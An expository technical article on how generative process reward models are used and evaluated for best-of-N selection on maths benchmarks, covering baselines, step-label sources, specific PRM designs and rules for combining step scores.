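# Using a generative model as a process reward model for best-of-N selection: how it is evaluated and what the evaluation measures

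## The selection procedure and the figures used to report it

Best-of-N selection is a method for improving a language model's answers. One model writes N solutions to the same problem, a second model scores them, and the highest-scoring solution becomes the answer. The second model is a process reward model (PRM) if it scores each step of a solution separately. A generative PRM gives its judgment through its ordinary text output, while a discriminative PRM has a replacement output layer that returns a number. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can also serve as PRMs.

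A team that builds a process reward model (PRM) usually reports how often the solutions the PRM selects have the right answer, and offers a high figure as evidence that the PRM is good at checking steps. But the figure also depends on the number of candidates (N), the model that wrote them, the rule that combines step scores into one score, and how the team grades answers, so it is often unclear how much of the figure reflects step checking.

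### Why sample several solutions

Language models do better on a maths problem when they write out their working. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) called this working a chain of thought, "a series of intermediate reasoning steps", and obtained it by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Each step builds on the ones before, so one error can make all the later steps wrong. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) noted that the models of that time could not correct their own errors, and that a solution that went off course soon became unrecoverable.

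A model samples each token from a probability distribution, so a second attempt at the same problem can produce a different solution. If a model solves a problem in three attempts out of ten, a batch of ten attempts will usually contain a correct solution, and the remaining task is to find it. Cobbe and colleagues expected judging a solution to be easier than writing one. They sampled 100 solutions per problem and kept the one that a trained judge ranked highest, which improved results about as much as using a model 30 times larger.

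The generator, which many papers call the "policy model", is the model that writes the solutions. A verifier is any model that scores them. An outcome reward model (ORM) is a verifier that gives one score to the whole solution, and developers usually train it on whether the final answer was right. A process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on the individual steps.

### The protocol in order

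1. Choose problems with known final answers. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues released, and MATH, a harder set, are the usual choices. The stored answers are not always right. In one of the three sample problems that Cobbe and colleagues print, six people at a party drink 9, 8 and 5 sodas out of 36, which leaves 14, but the printed solution adds a stray 3 and gives 11. A verifier that picked the correct solution there would lose the point. (They estimate that under 2 percent of the problems have errors this serious.)
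2. Sample N solutions to each problem and store them as the candidate pool. Temperature sets how far the generator strays from its likeliest next token: at 0 it never does. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, drew 96 samples at temperature 1.0. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) has 64 at 0.7 for one of its generators, and takes the other two generators' candidates from earlier work. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) also uses 0.7, but with a tighter cut on unlikely tokens.
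3. Split each solution into steps, normally at line breaks. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, a paper from the Qwen team, split at blank lines.
4. Have the PRM score every step.
5. Combine the step scores into one score per solution with an aggregation rule, such as the lowest step score or the product of all of them.
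6. Keep the solution with the highest score.
7. Compare its final answer with the stored one. On GSM8K every answer is a whole number, so a program can do this by matching text.

The last step of the standard protocol counts a selected solution as a success if its final answer is correct, without checking the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues had annotators read selected solutions with correct final answers. With a generator fine-tuned on worked solutions, the annotators found at least one wrong step in 11.4 percent of the solutions chosen by vote and in 3.5 percent of those chosen with a PRM's help. The annotators disagreed a good deal, and the first figure could be anywhere from 4.8 to 18.0 percent.

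### Four figures and a small example

Selection accuracy is the share of problems for which the selected solution has the correct final answer. Papers report it as their main result.

Pass@N is the share of problems on which at least one of the N candidates is right. It is the upper limit on a selector's accuracy, because a selector can only choose from those candidates. Cobbe and colleagues called it test@N, and *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) reports it as Oracle@8.

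Majority vote, or maj@N, takes the most common final answer among the N candidates and needs no verifier. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, hypothesizing that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on an answer more than mistaken ones do. With 40 samples per problem, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 percent.

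The random-pick baseline is the accuracy of picking a candidate at random, which equals the average accuracy of the pool. Papers often report pass@1 instead, the accuracy of a single attempt. The two figures match only if the single attempt uses the same sampling settings as the pool. Cobbe and colleagues, for example, used temperature 0 for a single attempt and 0.7 for 100 candidates.

In another GSM8K problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The answer is 6 cookies per person. The five candidates below have invented step scores, and each candidate's overall score is its lowest step score.

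| Candidate | Steps | Answer | PRM step scores | PRM total | ORM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | 0.97, 0.94, 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| B | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 10 = 80; 80 ÷ 16 = 5 | 5 | 0.97, 0.30, 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| C | 2 dozen = 20; 4 × 20 = 80; 80 ÷ 16 = 5 | 5 | 0.35, 0.80, 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| D | 4 + 2 = 6 dozen; 6 × 16 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | 0.41, 0.22, 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
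| E | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 5 | 5 | 0.97, 0.94, 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.58 |

The PRM selects A, which is correct, and scores 1. The ORM selects B, which is wrong, and scores 0. Majority vote also scores 0, because three of the five candidates have the wrong answer, 5. The other two, A and D, are correct, so this problem adds 0.4 to the random-pick total. It adds 1 to pass@5, which requires only one correct candidate.

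Candidate D adds where it should multiply, then takes a dozen to be 16, and reaches the right answer by luck because the two errors cancel. A verifier that ranked D first would get the same score for selection accuracy as the one that ranked A first.

Some papers combine voting with scores by adding up the scores of the candidates that give each answer and choosing the answer with the largest total. Here 6 gets 0.94 + 0.22 = 1.16 and 5 gets 0.93, so the weighted vote selects 6. A quoted figure may come from plain best-of-N or a weighted vote, so the rule is worth checking. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports 93.3 percent on GSM8K and 48.1 percent on MATH for the generator DeepSeek-67B with 256 candidates. The GSM8K figure comes from plain best-of-N. The MATH figure comes from a weighted vote, and plain best-of-N gave 47.0 percent.

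Selection accuracy is hard to interpret without the other three figures. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports most of them for tasks that ask a model to apply written rules, such as a policy or a contract, to a case. Its scorers rate whole responses and so are not PRMs, but the same figures apply. Random pick gets 72.58 percent of decisions right at every N. The ceiling rises from 72.58 percent at N = 1 to 89.60 at N = 16, where the best scorer reaches 82.50. That scorer therefore gained 9.92 of the 17.02 points available above random pick. A scorer that saw only the final decision, without the reasoning, reached 80.81 percent, so most of the gain was available without reading the reasoning. This may be easier with rule-based decisions than with maths, since a scorer can judge a verdict such as "negative" from the case alone. The paper reports no majority vote, so it is unclear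 whether picking the most common of the sixteen decisions would have done as well.

Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team trained three PRMs on different labels and sampled eight solutions per problem on seven benchmarks. On average, the PRMs picked a correct solution for 64.4 to 65.5 percent of problems. Majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2 percent, which a comparison with pass@8 alone (74.7 percent) would not have shown. Zhang and colleagues give no figure for picking at random, so it is hard to say how much the PRMs improved on that.

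Pass@1, the starting point for selection, varies widely between generators. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tests PRMs with six generators on the same 500 MATH problems, and pass@1 ranges from 43.6 percent for the weakest generator to 79.2 percent for the strongest. A selection accuracy of 80 percent would be a gain of 36.4 percentage points with the weakest generator and 0.8 points with the strongest.

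### *Let's Verify Step by Step*

The modern form of the test, and much of the confidence in it, comes from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023). Sampling many solutions and keeping the best was already two years old. Uesato and colleagues had also compared process reward models (PRMs) with outcome reward models (ORMs) on GSM8K and found similar rates of wrong final answers, 14.1 percent with a PRM and 14.8 percent with an ORM.

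Lightman and colleagues worked at a larger scale and on harder problems. They collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps, released as PRM800K, and trained a PRM on them. They tested it on a 500-problem subset of MATH, which later papers call MATH500 and which Wang, Li and colleagues reused within the year. For each problem, they drew 1,860 solutions uniformly from the generator. According to OpenAI's notes to the released data, they discarded solutions that did not reach an answer within 1,024 tokens, so some problems had fewer candidates. They scored each solution by the product of its step probabilities and graded the top one by its final answer. The PRM's picks were right on 78.2 percent of problems (391 of 500), the ORM's on 72.4 percent (362), and majority vote's on 69.6 percent (348). The PRM's lead widened as N grew. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (Zhang,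 Wang and colleagues, 2024) is one of many papers that cite these percentages as the case for PRMs.

Lightman and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in their main comparison. The ORM was trained on a different and much larger set of solutions, 100 uniform samples per problem, while the PRM's training set was weighted heavily towards convincing wrong answers. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the data, they trained small verifiers on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. The verifiers trained on step labels still did better. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 samples per question, the PRM scored 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 for the ORM and 61.3 for majority voting.

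That is good evidence that step labels helped with that generator in 2023. But the three headline figures lack a random-pick baseline and pass@1860, and they are now dated. The strongest generator in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* solves 79.2 percent of the same 500 problems in a single attempt, one percentage point more than the 2023 result using the PRM to select from up to 1,860 candidates.

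### Where step labels come from

A PRM learns what a good step is from its labels, and there are three main ways to make them.

Uesato and colleagues had people label steps by marking the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that was incorrect or that made the right solution unreachable unless the solver undid it. They counted every step before the mistake as correct and every step from it onwards as incorrect. They removed about a fifth of the data because annotators agreed poorly or the problems were ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels. Few teams have repeated this kind of labeling at the scale of PRM800K because it is slow and expensive.

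Monte Carlo labels replace the annotator with more sampling. Wang, Li and colleagues had a model finish the solution eight times from a given step and counted how many continuations reached the stored answer. The soft label is the fraction that did, and the hard label is 1 if any did and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model continues candidate B from "8 × 10 = 80", and two of the eight continuations correct the mistake and reach the stored answer, 6. The soft label is 0.25, but the hard label is 1, so the wrong step enters the training data labelled as correct. A correct step can also be labelled as wrong if the model cannot finish the problem from there. Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team argue that such labels measure how likely the model is to succeed from a step, rather than whether the step is correct. The labels take little human time but a lot of computation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues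 ran 16 continuations from every step and ended with about 1.5 million labelled steps for each of two generators.

A language model can also judge whether each step is right. The Qwen team used a 72-billion-parameter model this way on 860,000 solutions, then tried keeping only those where the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on the location of the error. About 40 percent remained. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatic step labels can still be worse than those from model judges and human annotators, and that this kind of filtering makes them more reliable. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one system that uses human annotators only where the automatic signal is uncertain.

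The training labels do not fully determine what a verifier learns. Uesato and colleagues trained an ORM only on whether final answers were correct, yet its predictions agreed more closely with human step labels than with the outcome labels. They thought the effect might be specific to GSM8K, where it is hard to get the correct answer through incorrect reasoning.

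## How a generative model scores steps and how the scores are combined

Best-of-N selection ranks candidate solutions by numerical score, but a language model normally outputs text. Every PRM therefore needs a way to convert its judgment of a step into a number, and most also need a rule for combining the step scores into one score per solution. Both choices affect which candidate is selected, even when the model's judgments of the steps stay the same.

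### Two meanings of "generative"

A language model's output layer gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers of a discriminative PRM remove that layer, so the model can no longer generate text. Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team, for example, replaced the layer with two small linear layers that return a single score, and trained the model so that the score at the end of each step matched the step's label.

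A generative PRM keeps the output layer, and there are two quite different ways to use it. One is to ask whether a step is right and read off the probability of a label token such as "Yes" or "+". The model doesn't have to write anything, because the probability is available before any token is chosen. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, call this a direct generative PRM. The score of step t is

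$$r_t = P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{problem}, \text{steps } 1 \text{ to } t).$$

The other way is to have the model write out a check of the step before it gives a verdict. The score is still the probability of a label token, but it now also depends on the check, $v_t$, that the model has just written:

$$r_t = P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{problem}, \text{steps } 1 \text{ to } t, v_t).$$

Reading off a label token is more like using a discriminative PRM than writing a check, because it takes a single pass through the model and gives one number per step, with no reasons. Papers also differ on which PRMs they call discriminative. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a baseline trained to give a high probability to the token "+" after a correct step and "-" after an incorrect one, which is the label-token method. When a paper reports that generative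 PRMs beat discriminative ones, it may therefore be comparing models that write a check with models that don't.

### VisualPRM: one token per step

In *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters to score solutions to questions with images. They formatted each solution as a chat in which the first turn contains the image, the question and the first step, and each later turn adds one step. The model replies to every turn with "+" or "-". The training data has hard Monte Carlo labels based on 16 continuations from each step.

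To score a new solution, the team fills in every model reply with "+" and passes the whole chat through the model once. The model calculates a next-token distribution at every position in parallel, so a single pass gives the probability of "+" at every reply. Each probability is the score for that step, and the solution's score is the mean of its step scores.

The distribution at the third reply depends on everything before it, including the two "+" replies that the team filled in. So the model judges the third step in a chat where it seems to have approved the first two, even if it gave those "+" replies a low probability. This could make the model more lenient about steps that build on an earlier mistake, but it is hard to say how much this matters.

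Wang and colleagues also tried a version with three labels, for steps that raised, preserved or lowered the chance of reaching the right answer. They scored each step as P("+") − P("-"). Selection was worse with this version (37.4 percent against 41.1, using the mean of the step scores in both cases). They attribute this to noise in the labels, which is plausible because the difference between two estimated probabilities contains the errors of both.

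### ThinkPRM: a long check and one verdict

ThinkPRM, the model that Khalifa and colleagues built, writes a critique of each step in turn and ends each critique with "correct" or "incorrect". The full check can run to 8,192 tokens. The team then appends the question "Is the solution correct?" and calculates

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

Dividing by the sum removes any probability that the model gives to other tokens.

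This produces one score for the whole solution and no step scores, so ThinkPRM needs no aggregation rule. The step verdicts affect the score only because they are part of the text that comes before the question. ThinkPRM can also work without clear step boundaries. When the team gave it long solutions full of backtracking, it picked out steps from the text and checked those.

Like an outcome reward model, ThinkPRM gives each solution one final score. The formula doesn't require this score to agree with the step verdicts, so a check could mark the third step as incorrect and still end with a high probability of "yes". ThinkPRM's selection accuracy is therefore evidence about the verdict it reaches after checking the steps, and only indirectly about the step verdicts.

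The team had another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write checks of solutions from PRM800K. They kept a check only if it had a readable verdict for every step and those verdicts matched the human labels, which was true of about a fifth of the checks. The team trained on only 1,000 of the kept checks, containing about 8,000 step verdicts.

Training seems to help mostly by making the model's output usable more often. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter version gave an unusable output for 13.3 percent of solutions from one set of olympiad problems and 18.6 percent from another. In these cases it repeated itself, ran out of tokens or tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution. After training, the figure was 2.3 percent on both sets. In best-of-N, a candidate gets no score if its check ends without a verdict, so these failures can change which candidate is selected even if all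 the completed checks are accurate.

Khalifa and colleagues also noticed that once the model marks a step as incorrect, it becomes more likely to mark later steps as incorrect, including correct ones.

### GenPRM: analysis and code for every step

GenPRM judges one step at a time. It writes an analysis of the step, then Python code that tests the claims in the step. A separate program runs the code and adds the output to the text, and GenPRM then answers "Yes" or "No". The step's score is the probability of "Yes" given the problem, the steps so far and all the analyses, code and outputs up to that point.

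Zhao and colleagues give an example in which running code changes the verdict. The problem is to simplify cos 54° cos 4° − cos 36° cos 86°, and the solution begins by replacing cos 86° with sin 2°. GenPRM's analysis first accepts the step because cos(90° − x) equals sin x. The model then writes code to compare the two values, and the program prints "False". The model eventually computes 90 − 86 = 4, corrects the replacement to sin 4°, and outputs "No".

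The written analysis improves GenPRM's accuracy much more than the code does. On ProcessBench, a step benchmark for mathematics, a version that the team trained on the same data to give a label straight away had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy in locating errors, out of 100) of 60.0. GenPRM scored 79.3 with the analysis alone and 80.5 with the code and its output as well. Both GenPRM scores average eight checks.

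### VRPRM: one analysis, then a digit per step

Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *VRPRM*, use a cheaper arrangement for questions with images. Their model writes a single analysis of the complete solution, up to 1,024 tokens long. It then goes through the steps, and the software restricts each reply to one token, 0 or 1. The score of a step is the probability of 1:

$$r_t = P(1 \mid \text{image}, \text{problem}, \text{whole solution}, \text{analysis}, \text{earlier verdicts}, \text{step } t).$$

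The solution's score is the mean of these probabilities. Chen and colleagues separated the analysis from the verdicts because models that wrote both together often produced broken formatting or the wrong number of verdicts. In training, the first turn also contained the reference answer, which the model doesn't get during testing.

VRPRM and VisualPRM both give one probability per step, but VisualPRM scores the first step before it receives the second, while VRPRM receives the whole solution, including the final answer, before it scores anything. Having the whole solution can help, because a contradiction near the end may expose a mistake near the beginning. But a final answer that looks wrong could also lower the score of every step, including the correct ones. Good selection with VRPRM is therefore weaker evidence of step checking than one might infer from its per-step scores. One way to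 measure this effect would be to change only the last line of a solution and see how much the first step's score changes.

### Prompted judges

A developer can also skip the training and instruct a general-purpose model to mark each step as correct or incorrect. A natural score for the solution is then the share of steps marked correct. If the model marks four out of five steps correct, the solution scores 0.8, the mean of four 1s and a 0.

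Khalifa and colleagues found that small changes in the wording of the instruction moved a judge's F1 score by up to three or four points. Some instructions, including the one Zhao and colleagues used for judges on ProcessBench, have the judge stop at the first error. This works well for locating the first mistake but leaves the later steps without a verdict. Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong at the third step. The same verdicts then give a share of correct steps of 0.2 if the developer counts the unjudged steps as wrong, 0.9 if they are counted as right and 0.67 if they are left out.

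### What the designs cost

Chen and colleagues timed VRPRM and VisualPRM with the same protocol. VRPRM took 2.115 seconds per solution and generated 242 tokens, while VisualPRM took 0.405 seconds and generated about 10 tokens, one for each step. Most of the difference comes from VRPRM's written analysis. Without it, VRPRM took 0.551 seconds, but its F1 score on a step benchmark fell from 69.18 to 65.47.

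Checks that go through the steps in writing are even longer. GenPRM generated an average of 2,771 tokens per solution on MATH and 4,877 on Minerva Math, a harder set, or about 345 to 503 tokens per step. ThinkPRM's checks were mostly between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long.

| Design | What the model writes first | What the score is | Rule for combining steps | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
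| Discriminative PRM (Qwen team) | Nothing | A number for each step | Product | One pass, no output tokens |
| VisualPRM | Nothing | P("+") for each step | Mean | 0.4 seconds, about 10 tokens |
| VRPRM | One analysis of the whole solution | P(1) for each step | Mean | 2.1 seconds, 242 tokens |
| GenPRM | Analysis and code for each step | P(Yes) for each step | Minimum, mean or last | 2,771 to 4,877 tokens |
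| ThinkPRM | A critique of each step | P(yes) against P(no), once | None | Mostly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens |
| Prompted judge | Usually a critique of each step | Share of steps marked correct | Mean of 1s and 0s | Depends on the model and prompt |

The token counts come from different sets of problems, so they show only the rough scale. (GenPRM has three rules in the table because Zhao and colleagues define all three, without naming the one behind their best-of-N results.)

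Comparing a generative PRM with majority vote at the same N favours the PRM, because the comparison leaves out the computation used for scoring. If the PRM writes 3,000 tokens about each candidate, the same computation could have generated several more candidates for the vote.

### Why coarse judgments cause ties

Suppose a prompted judge checks eight candidates with five steps each. The share of a candidate's steps that the judge marks correct can take only six values: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If the judge approves every step in five of the candidates, all five tie for first place.

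The result then depends on how the software breaks the tie. If three of the five tied candidates have the right answer, a random choice among them succeeds 60 percent of the time. Many programs instead take the first tied candidate, so the order of the candidate pool matters. A judge that approved every step of every solution would always select the first candidate. If the pool listed correct solutions first, this judge would, without distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones, reach pass@N, the upper limit for any selector.

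Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with untrained judges from the InternVL2.5 family of vision-language models. The judges approved most steps, so they gave most solutions similar scores. With eight candidates per question, the 8-billion-parameter judge selected correct solutions for 33.2 percent of questions and the 78-billion-parameter judge for 34.2 percent, compared with 33.0 percent for random selection.

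The smaller judge may have been better at distinguishing between solutions than its verdicts suggest. A verdict of "correct" can come from a probability of 0.97 or 0.62, and that difference might have been enough to rank the candidates. VRPRM also replies only with 0 or 1, but its score is the probability underlying the digit, so two candidates with the same verdicts can get different scores.

Reading the probability helps less after the model has written a long check. If the model has just written that the third step is wrong, its next token is almost certain to be "no". Khalifa and colleagues list as a limitation that generative PRM scores cluster near 0 and 1. Exact ties may be rare, but the difference between 0.9998 and 0.9996 is probably weak evidence about which solution is better.

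### Averaging several checks

When a model writes a check before its verdict, most of its uncertainty is in the check. A second attempt might notice an error that the first one missed. So the remedy is to sample several checks and average their scores. For K checks of step t, GenPRM's score becomes

$$r_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{problem}, \text{steps } 1 \text{ to } t, v_t^{(i)}),$$

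with the earlier checks and the code outputs from each run also included. ThinkPRM does the same with its single score per solution. If two candidates both pass the first check, but over four checks one passes every time and the other only three times, their scores are 1 and 0.75 and the tie is gone.

Zhao and colleagues call this majority voting, although the formula is an average. GenPRM's "Maj@8" combines eight checks of the same candidate and is easy to confuse with the usual maj@8, a vote among the answers of eight candidates.

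The average of eight checks can still be noisy. If each check gives a clear yes or no, and the model would approve a solution 80 percent of the time, the average has a standard error of about 0.14. That is too large to reliably separate the solution from one that the model would approve 70 percent of the time. Averaging also helps only if the checks differ. GenPRM samples its checks at a temperature of 0.6, but VRPRM writes its analysis at temperature 0, where repeated runs would give essentially the same text. Averaging doesn't help if the model misses the same error every time, because the average stays at 1.

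Token use also grows quickly. At 2,771 tokens per check, checking each of eight candidates eight times takes about 177,000 tokens for one MATH problem.

Khalifa and colleagues compared averaging with using the same budget to have the model recheck its own work after a prompt such as "Let's verify again". The two methods selected about equally well, though averaging was slightly better at some budgets. Only averaging gives a finer scale, because a recheck still ends in one verdict whose probability is likely to be close to 0 or 1.

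### Four rules for combining step scores

For a solution with T steps and step scores $r_1, \ldots, r_T$, the usual aggregation rules are:

- minimum: the lowest of the step scores
- product: $r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_T$
- mean: $(r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_T)/T$
- last: $r_T$, the score of the final step

The choice can decide the winner. Suppose a PRM gives these scores to three candidates:

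| Candidate | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Mean | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | **0.90** | 0.53 | **0.90** | 0.90 |
| B | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | **0.64** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.99, 0.99, 0.4, 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.84 | **0.99** |

The minimum and the mean select A, the product selects B, and the last score selects C. If only one of the three has the right answer, the same step scores can lead to a right or wrong answer depending on the rule used to combine them.

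The product has the clearest justification. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. But the product penalises long solutions. Candidate B beats A, although each of its steps scores lower, because it has only two steps. If every step scores 0.95, a five-step solution gets 0.77 and a twenty-step solution gets 0.36.

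That penalty is right if one in twenty steps scored 0.95 is wrong, but often the scores don't match the error rate. A PRM may give 0.95 to steps that are nearly always right, and the product then unduly favours short solutions. The penalty also depends on how the developer splits the text into steps. Cutting every step in two can sharply lower a solution's product without changing the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues found that splitting at line breaks can make the steps too small, so when they generated solutions to train GenPRM, they had the generator number its steps instead.

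The minimum avoids most of this, since adding another good step usually leaves the lowest score unchanged. It fits the idea that a chain of reasoning is only as good as its worst step. But it relies on a single score, so one mistaken judgment can give a good solution a low score, and this is more likely in a long solution because the PRM has more steps to judge.

The mean is steadier because errors in individual scores partly cancel out, but many high scores can outweigh a low one. A solution with nineteen steps at 0.95 and one at 0.1 has a mean of 0.91, which beats a solution with twenty steps at 0.9. If the low score marks a real error, selecting by the mean picks the flawed solution over the sound one.

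Using only the last score discards the PRM's scores for the earlier steps, although those steps can still affect the last score. This seems an odd way to use a process reward model, but whether it makes sense depends on what the scores mean.

### When the last score makes sense

Zhang and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on the training labels. The product or the minimum is reasonable for a PRM trained on labels from human annotators or model judges, because its scores estimate whether each step is correct. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels predicts the outcome instead. Each of its scores already reflects the earlier steps, so multiplying them counts the same information several times.

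Suppose such a PRM scores two solutions to a hard problem. The first gets 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, rising at the third step because that step contains the key insight. The second gets 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. The second solution has the higher product (0.27 against 0.26) and the higher minimum (0.6 against 0.5). But the first solution's low early scores reflect the difficulty of the problem, and by the end the PRM rates it higher, at 0.95 against 0.8. Ranking by the last score therefore selects the first solution, and ranking by the mean does so narrowly (0.738 against 0.725).

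A simpler reason to expect the last score to do well is that it is the one score the PRM learned from the criterion used in the best-of-N test, which grades only the final answer. Once the final step has stated an answer, there is nothing left to continue, so the Monte Carlo label for that step just records whether the answer is right. The PRM has therefore had the same training at that step as an outcome reward model.

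Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team compared using the minimum, the product or the last of a PRM's step scores to score a whole response. When the PRMs were trained on Monte Carlo labels, the last score was significantly better than the other two across several models. When the labels came from humans or a model judge, the last score tended to do worse than the other two. The team adds that using only the last score departs from the original purpose of a PRM. If a PRM selects best when all its step scores but one are ignored, its selection accuracy is poor evidence that the other scores are any good.

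The other rules don't always avoid this problem. The team also found that for four publicly available PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, the lowest step score fell on the final step in more than 40 percent of solutions. In those solutions, the minimum and the last score are the same. Results reported with the minimum can therefore largely reflect the PRM's score for the final answer, even though taking the minimum sounds like a search for the weakest step.

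The case against multiplying forecasts doesn't directly apply to GenPRM, because its labels describe what each step contributed. Zhao and colleagues started from Monte Carlo estimates, but labelled a step as good if the chance of success after it was at least 80 percent of the chance before it. They then kept only the solutions where a model judge agreed with all the labels.

### How much the rule changes the result

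*VisualPRM* gives the clearest comparison of rules for combining step scores. Wang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per question from InternVL2.5-8B, scored the steps once with each PRM, and compared three rules across seven benchmarks. One rule, the maximum, takes the highest step score.

| Version of the PRM | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on every step | 40.4 | 41.1 | 35.9 |
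| Trained only up to the first wrong step | 40.3 | 40.6 | 37.0 |
| Trained on whether a step helped or hurt | 36.8 | 37.4 | 36.9 |

Picking at random gave 33.0 percent. With the best PRM, taking the mean of the step scores gained 8.1 points over random and taking the maximum gained only 2.9, so nearly two thirds of the gain depended on the choice of rule. The PRM scored 62.0 on a step benchmark in both cases, because the rule doesn't affect how it judges individual steps.

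The maximum is a poor rule for combining step scores because most solutions begin with an obviously fine step that scores close to 1, so nearly all of them have a high maximum. The mean and the minimum are more realistic options. The mean was ahead for all three PRMs, but only by 0.7 points or less, and a gap that small could easily change with another generator or set of questions.

Wang and colleagues didn't test the last score. VisualPRM was trained on Monte Carlo labels, so by the Qwen team's argument the last score might have worked better than the mean. VRPRM also uses the mean and was trained on Monte Carlo labels, but Chen and colleagues kept only the clear-cut ones, dropping steps whose estimated chance of success was between 0.125 and 0.75. Many early steps whose estimates are low only because the problem is hard would fall in that range, so the case for the last score is weaker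 for VRPRM.

The choice of rule can also bias a comparison between verifiers. Zhang and colleagues used the product of the step scores for every PRM in their main best-of-8 tables, including PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, for which they found the last score to be better. Two of the three PRMs that did worse than majority vote in their first experiment were trained on such labels. The better of the two was only 0.7 points behind majority vote, so a different rule might have closed the gap.

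*Process Reward Models That Think* compares ThinkPRM with a baseline that Khalifa and colleagues trained on human step labels from PRM800K. Following earlier work, they used the baseline's score for the last step as its score for the whole solution. The Qwen team found that, for PRMs trained on human labels, the product and the minimum of the step scores worked better than the last score. No aggregation rule could lower ThinkPRM's results in the same way, so part of its lead over the baseline may come from the rule used for the baseline.

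Using one rule for every verifier can therefore favor some verifiers over others. Using the best rule for each verifier is fairer, but only if the developer chooses it on a separate set of problems. If the developer instead tries four rules on the test problems and reports the highest figure, the verifier has four chances to score well by luck, compared with one for majority vote.

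## What the mathematics of selection predicts

A few short formulas show how much selection accuracy can change with the number of candidates, problem difficulty and answer format, even when the verifier stays the same.

### The ceiling for one problem and for a benchmark

Suppose a generator solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case at least one candidate is right:

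$$\text{pass@}N = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If each attempt is independently correct with probability p = 0.3, the ceiling on best-of-N accuracy is 30 percent for one attempt, 76 percent for four and 94 percent for eight. For any p above zero, the ceiling approaches 100 percent as the number of attempts grows. Even a problem that the generator solves once in a thousand attempts has a pass@1000 of 63 percent.

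A benchmark contains problems with different values of p, and its curve is the average of their curves. Putting the average p into the formula overestimates the result. If the generator solves one problem 60 percent of the time and another never, the average p is 0.3, and the formula gives a pass@8 of 94 percent. The actual pass@8 is about 50 percent, because eight attempts almost always solve the first problem and no number of attempts solves the second.

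*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses public data in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average MATH problem 27 percent of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include at least one correct answer for 96 percent of them. The measured solve rates give only 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Two generators with the same pass@1 can therefore differ greatly in how much a verifier can improve on a single attempt.

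### A verifier that accepts or rejects

In the simplest model, an imperfect verifier accepts a correct solution with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, then picks at random among the solutions it accepted.

A candidate is both right and accepted with probability pt, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The chance that the verifier accepts a given candidate is the sum of the two, s = pt + (1 − p)f. The verifier accepts at least one of N candidates with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, and the one it picks is then right with probability pt/s. So

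$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}\,\bigl(1 - (1-s)^N\bigr).$$

Iyengar proves a more general version that allows several generators. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the accuracy approaches

$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

Suppose a candidate is correct with probability p = 0.3, and the verifier accepts correct candidates with probability t = 0.9 and wrong ones with probability f = 0.2. Then pt = 0.27 and (1 − p)f = 0.14, so accuracy approaches 0.27/0.41, or 66 percent, as N grows. At N = 8 it is 65 percent, even though 94 percent of pools contain a correct solution (pass@8). The verifier accepts too many wrong solutions, and drawing more candidates adds accepted correct and wrong solutions in the same proportion.

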